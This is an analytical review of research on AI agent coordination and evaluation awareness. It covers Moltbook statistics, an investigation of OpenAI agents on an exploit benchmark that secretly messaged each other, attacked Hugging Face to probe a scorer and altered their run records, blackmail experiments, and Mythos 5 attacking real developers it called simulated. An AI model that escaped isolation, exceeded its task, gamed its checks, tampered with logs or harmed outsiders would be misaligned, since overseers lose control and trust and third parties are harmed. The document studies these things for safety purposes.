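Agents on Moltbook rarely held conversations. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments responded to a post rather than to another comment, and that only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts over 40 days. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment ever received a reply, and in 91.4% the post's author never came back to comment.

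The checklist probably explains much of this, because until a redesign around 1 March it did not include looking for replies. Automation also inflated the number of comments. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports that Zenity Labs found the heartbeat made agents reread the same posts and comment on them every 30 minutes. Short threads are also weak evidence against coordination, since an agent could read a call to strike and join in without replying.

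A more useful question is whether agents changed after reading each other's posts. Li and colleagues studied 38,830 agents that had posted by 8 February. They measured how closely an agent's posts resembled another agent's post before and after it commented on that post, using sets of about 20 posts. On average the resemblance did not grow, and the results were much the same for posts picked at random from the same day. Agents also didn't move towards the kinds of posts that had earned them upvotes.

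The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received recommendations that pointed to real accounts or posts. This is good evidence that most agents had little lasting influence on what others wrote. It is weaker evidence about what others did, because an agent that read a security warning and changed its owner's passwords might keep posting as before. An average could also hide a few exceptions like Eudaemon_0.

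In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) followed 90,704 agents for three weeks and looked for information cascades, in which something spreads from one agent to others. They found 10,323, of which 97% were memes or phrases and only six involved behaviour. Even the total may be too high, because two agents using the same short phrase could count as a cascade, and copies of the same model often produce the same wording without any contact.

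Yee and Koh also looked for agents working together. Out of 60,045 technical threads, they found 164 with at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of activity. They scored each thread from 0 to 1 and counted 0.5 or more as a success. About 11 of the 164 threads (6.7%) succeeded, and the group threads scored 0.88 standard deviations below comparable threads with a single agent. The researchers warn that groups may have formed around harder problems.

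The scoring is a bigger problem. Code and valid syntax were worth a combined 0.5, while discussion was worth at most 0.3. A thread could therefore succeed if one agent posted working code and the others contributed nothing, and a group that solved a problem through advice alone would always fail. *Governance by Design* (2026) interprets the 6.7% as detectable but unreliable coordination, although this score can't detect coordination.

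Moltbook may also have given agents little reason to work together. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that coordination depends on a shared task with real consequences, which the agents on the July 2026 message board had. Such a task is not enough by itself, though. The paper also cites Silo-Bench, where agents can solve problems only by pooling what they know. Agents communicated actively in more than 1,600 runs, but groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest ones.

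### Did the strike happen?

Nobody appears to have established whether any agents went on strike on 1 March. Alexander wrote in early February that agents' strikes "fizzle out", so this is not evidence of what happened a month later.

Moltbook's posts would be a poor place to look for evidence that the strike took place. The strikers planned to change models for a day, not to stop posting, and the archive that Yee and Koh used doesn't record which model an agent runs on. The evidence would be in the agents' settings and in their owners' bills from companies such as Anthropic. Three strikers would make no visible difference to a company's total traffic.

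Posting did fall sharply at about that time, from 33,868 posts a day to 17,616. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop to the redesigned checklist, which included the rule "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". Their comparison splits the data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine captured the new version. Posting stayed at the lower level for days, whereas the strike was planned to last 24 hours.

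Alexander doubted that agents able to complete only about four hours' worth of human work could organise a strike a month ahead. But each striker needed only to change one setting on the right day, and a note in its files could have reminded it. Getting permission to change its model and being willing to strike may have been bigger obstacles. Alexander found that most agents were reluctant even to think of themselves as workers.

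### "Not too real yet"

Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet" mainly because agents quickly dropped what they started. They could invent a religion and write its manifesto in one sitting, but most projects attracted no other agents, or only one or two that offered help and did nothing more. Later data from Zhang and colleagues support this, showing that 47.3% of communities became inactive within an hour of their creation.

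Crustafarianism lasted longer, and the owner of its founding agent said it had organised itself "while I slept". Alexander suspected that such exceptions depended on human guidance, a standing prompt to keep going, or unusual software like Eudaemon_0's messaging app. He said he had no conclusive evidence for this, and Li's timing data do not provide it either.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns of human communities, such as a few posts attracting most of the attention. These patterns are only slight evidence of coordination, because a feed that promotes popular posts could concentrate attention in the same way even if the agents never influenced each other.

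Agents could create ("mint") cryptocurrency tokens by posting a short line of code, and thousands of these posts soon appeared. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that agents can coordinate quickly and on a large scale when they have a direct incentive. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, minting made up 64.1% of the posts in Moltbook's largest community by 9 March, which works out at more than 500,000 posts.

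The minting was real in the sense that each post was itself an act of minting. But each agent, or its owner, had a reason to mint regardless of what the others did, much as two purchasing agents may independently choose the cheaper supplier. Owners also seem to have directed some of the minting. Zhang and colleagues found the same minting message posted 2,411 times under 136 names. To show that minting spread between agents, researchers would need to compare agents that had seen others' minting posts with similar agents that had not.

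Alexander describes a much smaller case that is better evidence of genuine coordination. One agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it. A few accepted, and at least one seems to have been paid. These agents had little reason to review the product before they read the offer. The product belonged to the first agent's owner, so the idea may well have come from a human, but Alexander was willing to believe that the reviewers had done the work and collected the money without human help.

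## How was it shown that agents coordinated in the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but expected an automated scorer to check their records and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed with the flags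 they already had.

Outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could read the agents' reasoning and actions as well as their messages, whereas researchers studying Moltbook could see little beyond the posts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the results in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They conclude that the agents coordinated on a large scale, and give several kinds of evidence that rule out different other explanations.

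No person seems to have asked the agents to coordinate, and their instructions limited them to the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that they learned to coordinate from training in which agents work together through an approved tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool found other ways to communicate during training, which OpenAI says then reinforced this behaviour.

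### Who wrote the messages and who read them

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and about 1,300 run records, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. To check whether the messages matched the records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI model search the records for the action that posted each one. It found the action for 93 messages. It linked six more to a likely author, for instance because a record broke off shortly before the message appeared, and could not identify a likely author for the last one.

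This rules out the possibility that people were writing the posts, which was hard to do on Moltbook. It also settles a doubt about how many agents were posting. Until the investigators had enough run records, they weren't sure that each name on the board belonged to one agent, because the messages alone would have looked much the same if a few agents had used hundreds of names.

The investigators also tried to measure positive listening. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, pick out the most important messages each agent read and rate from 1 to 5 how much each message changed what the agent did. They squared the ratings, so a message that redirected its reader counted for 25 and one that barely mattered counted for 1. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of all messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Among messages rated highly important, about 90% did.

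These ratings are weaker evidence than a message replacement test, because Sol judged each message's influence by reading what the agent wrote and did next. The investigators couldn't run that test on most of the agents, because about 95% of them used an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. The rest used Sol, which is still available, so someone could still run the test on them.

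Two mistakes by the agents come close to such a test. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. The supposed sender had given no such order, so a plan it already shared with the responding agent can't explain the response. Another agent noticed the interval between two waves of restarts on the agents' machines, predicted a third and persuaded others to hurry their experiments. The restarts didn't come when predicted, so the others weren't reacting to a real event. They might have independently made the same wrong guess from the first two waves, but the warning is a simpler explanation.

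The run records can also show when agents had the same idea independently. On the evening of 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent set one up because the main page was too crowded. Wijk and colleagues think this agent had not seen the first mailbox. Later, another agent looked at a mailbox that was seven minutes old, wrote in its reasoning that it would use this new convention, and made its own. From the board alone, all three cases would look like a custom spreading from agent to agent.

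### Assignments, holds and vetoes

The agent that founded the board later met a second agent that had the same task but was allowed by OpenAI to do much more work. The founder sent its notes to the second agent, whose reasoning shows that it skipped one line of enquiry because it read in the notes that the founder had already covered it.

The newcomer became the board's main coordinator for the next two days. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The investigators picked 30 runs at random and found that 9 had received work that led back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

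The coordinator noted "too many duplicate efforts" in its reasoning and gave different agents different parts of the work. Earlier experiments showed that copies of a model often struggle to divide up work without contact. The assignments therefore weaken the argument that the agents came up with the same projects independently because they were copies of one model facing the same obstacle.

However, the count of 9 in 30 measures only which agents received assignments, and an agent can ignore an assignment. The evidence that agents carried them out comes from individual cases. For example, the coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software in the agents' own tasks, and assigned agents to look for a link. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. It may have been responding to their reports, but its record ends soon afterwards,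 so it may have stopped running.

Orders to wait are especially useful evidence of coordination, because an agent that already wants to act has little reason to hold back unless it has read the order. On 11 July, a leading agent in the attack asked the others to hold while it prepared its next step. OpenAI quotes another agent's reasoning: "Need respect JAN hold." A different agent had paused because Hugging Face was outside its task, but when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

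One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked on the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. The first agent then noted the veto in its reasoning and decided not to send the email.

In another case, the agents came close to what Bratman calls mutual support. A team relied on a shared file that only one member, its owner, was supposed to change. The file disappeared and the owner didn't respond. A teammate with a copy hesitated to break the rule, looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, and announced a countdown so that others could object. When nobody did, it restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and held off making changes of its own.

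Agents also ignored orders. One complained that another kept blocking a shared queue despite requests to pause. Another said it would take a risky step unless somebody vetoed it, waited about 40 seconds for replies, and went ahead when none came. Anyone who read only its announcement might think it had consulted the group.

### The move to Hugging Face

Early on 11 July, an agent found a first way into Hugging Face's systems. A second agent did the same and posted its results. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the news was more important than its current project, and it switched.

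The timing is evidence against the agents having turned to Hugging Face independently. If they had, we would expect them to do so at different times, depending on when they started and how their own tasks were going. The run records gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated most of them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the rest, half the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. A few were wrong by much more, in one case by nine hours, but such errors are too rare to make hundreds of agents appear to shift together.

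The investigators checked whether the attackers were agents that already wanted to break into Hugging Face and had come to the board for help. They looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. These agents had come to the board for other reasons, so a late influx of would-be attackers can't explain why they took part.

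The agents that used the board may still have been unusually willing to cheat. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. It also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. The best comparison would be with agents that were equally stuck and persistent but never found the board. Tens of thousands of agents ran in these tests, but the investigators got most of their run records by searching for agents that had used the board. If few of the other agents tried to reach Hugging Face, the case that the messages caused the attack would be much stronger.

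The agents may also have each been pursuing their own interests after hearing the same news, rather than acting together. Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier runs. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

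The agents' later behaviour is better evidence of coordination than the figures, which would also fit a gold rush, where one person's discovery changes what thousands of others do but each digs for himself. The agents posted the access they gained for others to use, and often specialised in different parts of the attack, which other agents assigned. So most of them probably joined for their own reasons after hearing the news, and began coordinating once they had joined.

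Some agents read the same messages and refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and another that reasoned, "We should not."

### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could leave an agent unable to finish its task. On 9 July, one agent agreed to try something that might permanently crash its run, and promised to report back. It never reported back, and its record ends right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes the other agents grew concerned, and they eventually warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

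An agent that used the board only to help with its own task would have no reason to volunteer. Direct exchanges of favours don't explain much of this behaviour either, because the investigators found only a few. As discussed earlier, an agent's commitment to a plan is hard to observe unless the agent would gain by abandoning it. These experiments created that situation without anyone designing it.

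How much commitment the agents showed depends on what they thought they were giving up. Agents described themselves as "poisoned" once they had seen a flag obtained by cheating, because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers, and the recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and reminded poisoned agents that they had nothing to lose. One agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but then reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero".

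The agents were wrong about the scorer, so a poisoned agent that wrecked its run gave up a real chance of success. But this is evidence of commitment only to the extent that the agent expected to lose something, and many of the agents that volunteered expected to lose little or nothing.

One agent that thought it had more to lose behaved differently. It had been the first to propose a type of experiment that would send the others information about the scorer, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. The agent prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission but removed it minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own task too great for the likely benefit. This single case suggests that at least some agents limited how much they would risk to help others.

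Promises mattered too. One agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that the results would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent weighed the budget it would lose against "continuity and fairness" and concluded, "We'll honor." Running the experiment would have been impressive follow-through, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that the agent did so.

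### What one agent could not have done alone

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't watch its own scoring, but it could arrange for some information about the scoring to reach the other agents on the board after it had stopped. Attempts on 9 July showed that this was possible but revealed little. On 10 July, the coordinator assigned several agents to continue the work and find volunteers, but the next round of attempts failed. On 11 July, a new volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen other agents, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

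A lone agent couldn't have learned this from its own scoring, no matter how capable it was or how long it ran, so the messages weren't just chatter while each agent did its own work. The same reasoning applies to the arithmetic experiment with shared notes, where neither agent could calculate the product without the other's number.

Whether a single agent could have matched the group's other achievements, such as its shared tools, is more a matter of judgment. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have matched several of them, but acknowledge that this is hard to know without experiments. One experiment would be to give a single agent as much computing power as the whole group used on a project and see how far it got.

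It is also doubtful how much the coordination helped the agents. They found no general way past the scorer in the week the investigators studied. Wijk and colleagues find it difficult to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. OpenAI points out that some agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, and that this did not improve their scores.

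Coordination can be genuine even if it fails. But the agents' failure matters when estimating how much more a group of agents can achieve than one agent, because the number of participants and messages is weak evidence of that.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 run records. They report that OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They received records covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board only on the third visit, and so much of the evidence above comes from two days' work.

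The investigators could not have read all the records themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). They relied on Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's deceptive submission to Hugging Face without making clear that the submission was malicious. The investigators warn that Sol may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

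Sol had also been one of the models in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the investigators don't believe Sol deceived them, but that Cotra said there was no way to confirm this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check, since that model would be less likely to share Sol's biases.

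The influence ratings, the motives and the figure of more than 90% depend much more on Sol's judgment than the other evidence does, because they rest on how Sol classified what it read. A person can check whether an action posted a certain message, or whether a run ended just after a risky experiment. The investigators also had Sol search all the records for large joint projects and team structures, but had no time to read and use much of the analysis. The rest of that analysis might have revealed more coordination, or shown that some of it was less orderly than the best examples suggest.

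Critics have objected to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any information not already public. It also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and decides whether outsiders get similar access in future. Wijk and colleagues say that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, though OpenAI covered about $400,000 of model use. They say that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

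These terms are a bigger problem for questions the investigators could not pursue, such as how training produced the behaviour, than for whether the agents coordinated. OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a conspiracy among its own agents. OpenAI also reports that they coordinated, but this only partly confirms the finding because OpenAI relied on the same records and the investigators' work. Hugging Face provides more independent evidence of the attack itself, which it disclosed on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to the agents.

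The records were not entirely reliable, because agents had altered a small part of them, affecting about 7% of the runs. The changes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But more careful changes would be harder to find. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the investigators' finding, which came from records that OpenAI gave them, unless OpenAI and the investigators are describing different logs.

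An action log is therefore good evidence only if the agents couldn't change it, and investigators should compare it with a record kept somewhere else. In this case, they could compare the run records with the copy of the message board, and both with Hugging Face's own logs. In the supplier example, the retailer could ask supplier B which orders it had received.

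## Do agents behave differently when they take the situation for fiction or a test?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, but the company was real. On Moltbook, some agents wrote about uprisings and did nothing further. An agent's behaviour may depend partly on whether it treats its situation as real, as a story or as a test. If so, when two agents write a plot or refuse to in one kind of situation, that is weak evidence of what they would do in another.

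### Playing a character

A language model predicts what text comes next, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses this to explain how chatbots behave. The software starts each conversation with a hidden passage describing a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues as that character would. The conversation adds to the description and can override it. Because the training text includes many novels and screenplays, the model can play whatever character the conversation seems to call for, including the rejected lover and the AI that turns on people to save itself.

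Two agents can therefore write a convincing plot when neither has a plan. If one writes that humans are reading their messages, replying as a fellow conspirator fits the genre better than asking about stock levels, and each such reply makes the next one more likely. An owner who tells an agent to be provocative, as some did on Moltbook, makes this kind of exchange more likely to start.

A model playing twenty questions can seem to have an object in mind when it doesn't. A person who says "I'm thinking of an object" has usually picked one, but a model that writes this may not have, and can simply give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

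An investigator can treat a plot the same way. If the northern agent writes that it has a secret plan for Tuesday, the investigator can ask for the plan and generate the answer twenty times. Twenty different plans would suggest that the agent had not settled on one. Identical answers are less informative, because the model may produce the most obvious plan each time. An agent can also settle on a plan by writing it down privately, as Shanahan and colleagues point out, so the investigator should check its chain of thought and notes first.

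A plot can cause harm even if the agents take it for fiction. Shanahan and colleagues warn that an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a part. An agent playing a conspirator, for example, may place a real order to stay in character.

The role-play account is more useful for explaining why models write plots than for predicting whether they will act on them. It mainly describes models before reinforcement learning, and the researchers who proposed it were unsure how well it applies after that training. Developers now reward agents for finishing tasks, which may do more than any story to make them act.

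### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

In 2025, Anthropic connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and gave them almost no instructions beyond remarks such as "You have complete freedom". The model's system card, a safety report released with it, describes the results. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or nearly empty messages. Across 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation.

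Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and did not deliberately train the model to behave this way. The copies clearly influenced each other's writing, but they had no task to carry out. Agents could produce an equally elaborate exchange about a strike in the same way.

The set-up partly explains why the copies' conversations became mystical. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still talked about consciousness and gratitude, but usually stopped before the mystical stage. The later messages were therefore largely the result of software prompting the copies for more replies after the conversation had reached a natural end. Anyone reading a long exchange between agents should check whether the agents could have stopped.

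Claude also drifted into the same spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role. One of these conversations began with Claude setting out a criminal network with darknet nodes, cryptocurrency laundering and kill switches, and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." Someone who read only the early messages would have had good reason for alarm, but the plot had disappeared by the end.

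What two idle agents talk about seems to vary with the model, so it is a poor guide to what agents in general are inclined to do. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached the spiritual stage within the first half of a dialogue and stayed there, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on later tests at Anthropic, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%).

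### When a model says whether it is in a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that its situation is, or may be, a test. The best-known evidence that it affects behavior comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues. They gave each model control of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

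The researchers didn't decide which runs Claude would take for real, so the results don't establish the obvious interpretation, that Claude behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. Claude may have thought more carefully in some runs, and so both noticed the artificial set-up and rejected blackmail. It may also have been leaning towards one course of action before it judged whether the situation was real.

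The instruction to think about tests could also have affected the result. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models (models anyone can download) voiced almost no evaluation awareness in scenarios of this kind. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated that awareness even in capable models. Claude might therefore have behaved differently if it had not been told to think about tests.

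### Changing the belief inside the model

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the model's apparent belief. For *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, in which one request named a plausible website or organisation and the other named an obviously made-up one. They trained a probe to distinguish passages of reasoning that mentioned a test from those that did not, then edited the models to strengthen or weaken the pattern used to tell them apart. In one model, QwQ-32B, the share of answers that showed evaluation awareness was 17.7% before the edits, 57.9% after strengthening and 0.8% after weakening.

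The edits did not significantly change how often the models carried out these written requests. They did change how often the models carried out tasks that called for tools, but not always in the same direction. Strengthening test awareness led models to carry out more of the harmful tasks that looked hypothetical. Weakening it doubled the number of realistic harmful tasks that another model, Qwen3-32B, carried out.

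These results make more sense if "this is a test" can mean two things to a model. It may believe that someone is checking its conduct, which gives it a reason to behave well, or that nothing around it is real, which gives it less reason to hold back. Abdelnabi and Salem's edits changed both beliefs. In QwQ-32B, strengthening the pattern also raised the share of answers that treated the scenario as made up from 32.0% to 71.2%, so the experiment can't show which belief was responsible.

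Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar change that Anthropic made to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features related to "fake or suspicious content", Claude mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This fits the idea that it had behaved well partly because it suspected a test. But suppressing these features might also have made Claude worse at noticing suspicious requests, which could increase misbehaviour by itself.

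Other researchers have found smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on open-weight models in which inserting or deleting remarks about tests had at most a small effect on the answers. Awareness of a test clearly can change behavior, but the size and direction of the change depend on the model and the task.

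### Real people that a model called simulated

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real software developers who were not part of the test. It described them as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this belief explained the attack.

The researchers resumed the task from a summary of the model's progress and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that one of the developers was a real person with no part in the test. A simulator without internet access answered the model's tool calls, so nothing the model did could reach a real person. In separate copies of the same situation, the researchers asked the model directly about the developer.

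Given about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it went on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even when given all 16 pieces. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5's arguments were also poor. It often concluded that the developer must be simulated because the code came with a file of instructions for an AI assistant, even though many real programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. They interpret this as motivated reasoning. If they are right, a model's remark that everything is simulated may be a justification for what it was going to do anyway.

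Such a remark isn't good evidence about the situation either. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of real internal use showed signs of a model taking its situation for a simulation.

### Suspicions that a model doesn't mention

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues report results from the UK AI Security Institute, which compared Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When researchers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

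An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its behaviour even when its reasoning doesn't mention that suspicion. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add a certain kind of annotation to their code more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then regenerated the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The gap in annotation use between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0% for one model and 65.3% for a smaller one.

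Automatic searches for such remarks can also return false positives. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), researchers checked the cases their search had found in models other than Claude, and all were either false positives or ambiguous.

Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. In 100 simulated scenarios based on the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on outsiders in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of its conduct rather than its skill) in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

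Developers may increase this awareness without intending to. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often one open model mentioned being in a test.

### Does it change how groups behave?

There is less evidence about groups. In one experiment in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), researchers told all the agents they were in an evaluation, and the agents still colluded. So awareness of a test doesn't rule out collusion, though it might make it rarer. The Hugging Face incident is a stronger example, since the agents attacked mainly because of the scorer they expected.

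One agent's remark could also change how the others treat the situation. If the northern agent writes "none of this is real", the southern agent may become more willing to join a price pact, or may start performing for an audience. An investigator could check this with a message replacement test on that sentence.

### The comparison with ape language research

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on *scheming* (AI systems covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend) repeats mistakes from the 1970s, when many researchers believed that apes were learning human language. A chimp called Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers wrote down the most impressive moments without working out how often they would happen by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted what his chimp Nim signed,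 he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange, similar to Alice's "to me to me".

In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People retelling it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the blackmail scenario, which put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal.

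They add that many experiments can't distinguish scheming from following confusing instructions. If a user tells a model to recommend one dessert and then mentions that another is better, the model may waver between the two, and nobody would find this alarming. If it wavers in the same way between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown, much of the menace comes from the story around the choice.

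Collusion experiments could use a similar control. Colosseum gave pairs of agents a private instruction to maximise their joint reward. Another pair could receive a harmless private instruction, such as to choose tickets in alphabetical order. If the agents followed both instructions equally readily, the experiment would mainly be measuring obedience.

One reply to the criticism is that a single case is enough to show that something is possible, and that a company looking for a model's worst failures doesn't need to know how common they are. Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out. The player may be a cheat or may have made a mistake, and we can tell only by seeing whether it happens repeatedly. Which side is right depends on the question. The agents that obtained part of the scorer's command in July 2026 showed that a group could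 do this, but finding out how often agents would try takes repeated runs and controls.

The objection to words such as "pretending" and "willing" is less convincing. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose behaviour when playing a gangster is weak evidence of the actor's own desires. But an actor has a life offstage, whereas on the role-play account a model is always playing some part, including when it works as a purchasing agent. Describing that character's goals is useful if it helps to predict what the agent will order. The comparison is a good reason to check whether the agent shows the same goals in other situations.

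Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI models, unlike chimps, are becoming more capable every few months, and that waiting for every possible control can make a result less useful. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at the same institute, later came closer to what Summerfield's group asked for by varying the evidence step by step, running each version 25 times and comparing several models.

### Building a fairer test

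To find out whether coordination depends on how real the situation looks, an investigator needs pairs of scenarios that differ in nothing else. In the supplier case, B's website could look genuine in one version and carry a "demo" label in the other, with no real orders in either. The investigator would run both versions with and without the northern agent's proposal, on days when A is cheaper, and count the southern agent's orders from B. The results might look like this:

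| | Website looks genuine | Website says "demo" |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal delivered** | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **Proposal removed** | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In this invented example, the proposal adds 4 orders when the website looks genuine and 12 when it looks fake. Anyone who ran only the fake-looking version would overestimate how much the agents coordinate when money seems to be at stake. If the proposal instead added more orders when the website looked genuine, the agents might be holding back when they suspect a test.

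Making a scenario look real is difficult. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that probes inside Llama-3.3-70B could distinguish test prompts from real ones, and that the probes classified existing safety tests as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to find out which features reveal that a scenario is a test, using records of the institute's everyday work with Claude. If a model becomes suspicious even during ordinary work in the test environment, the environment is the cause. If only the risky tasks make it suspicious, the problem may be unavoidable, because companies probably don't give models such tasks in real life.

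Telling the agents that the situation is real may not help much. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the sign § to its answer when it recognised a test. On a set of exam questions, it did so 99.7% of the time. Telling the model that it was in deployment lowered the rate only to 98.3%, but telling it that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to 0.1%. The model may simply have learned to react to the word "evaluation", but investigators should at least try more than one wording.

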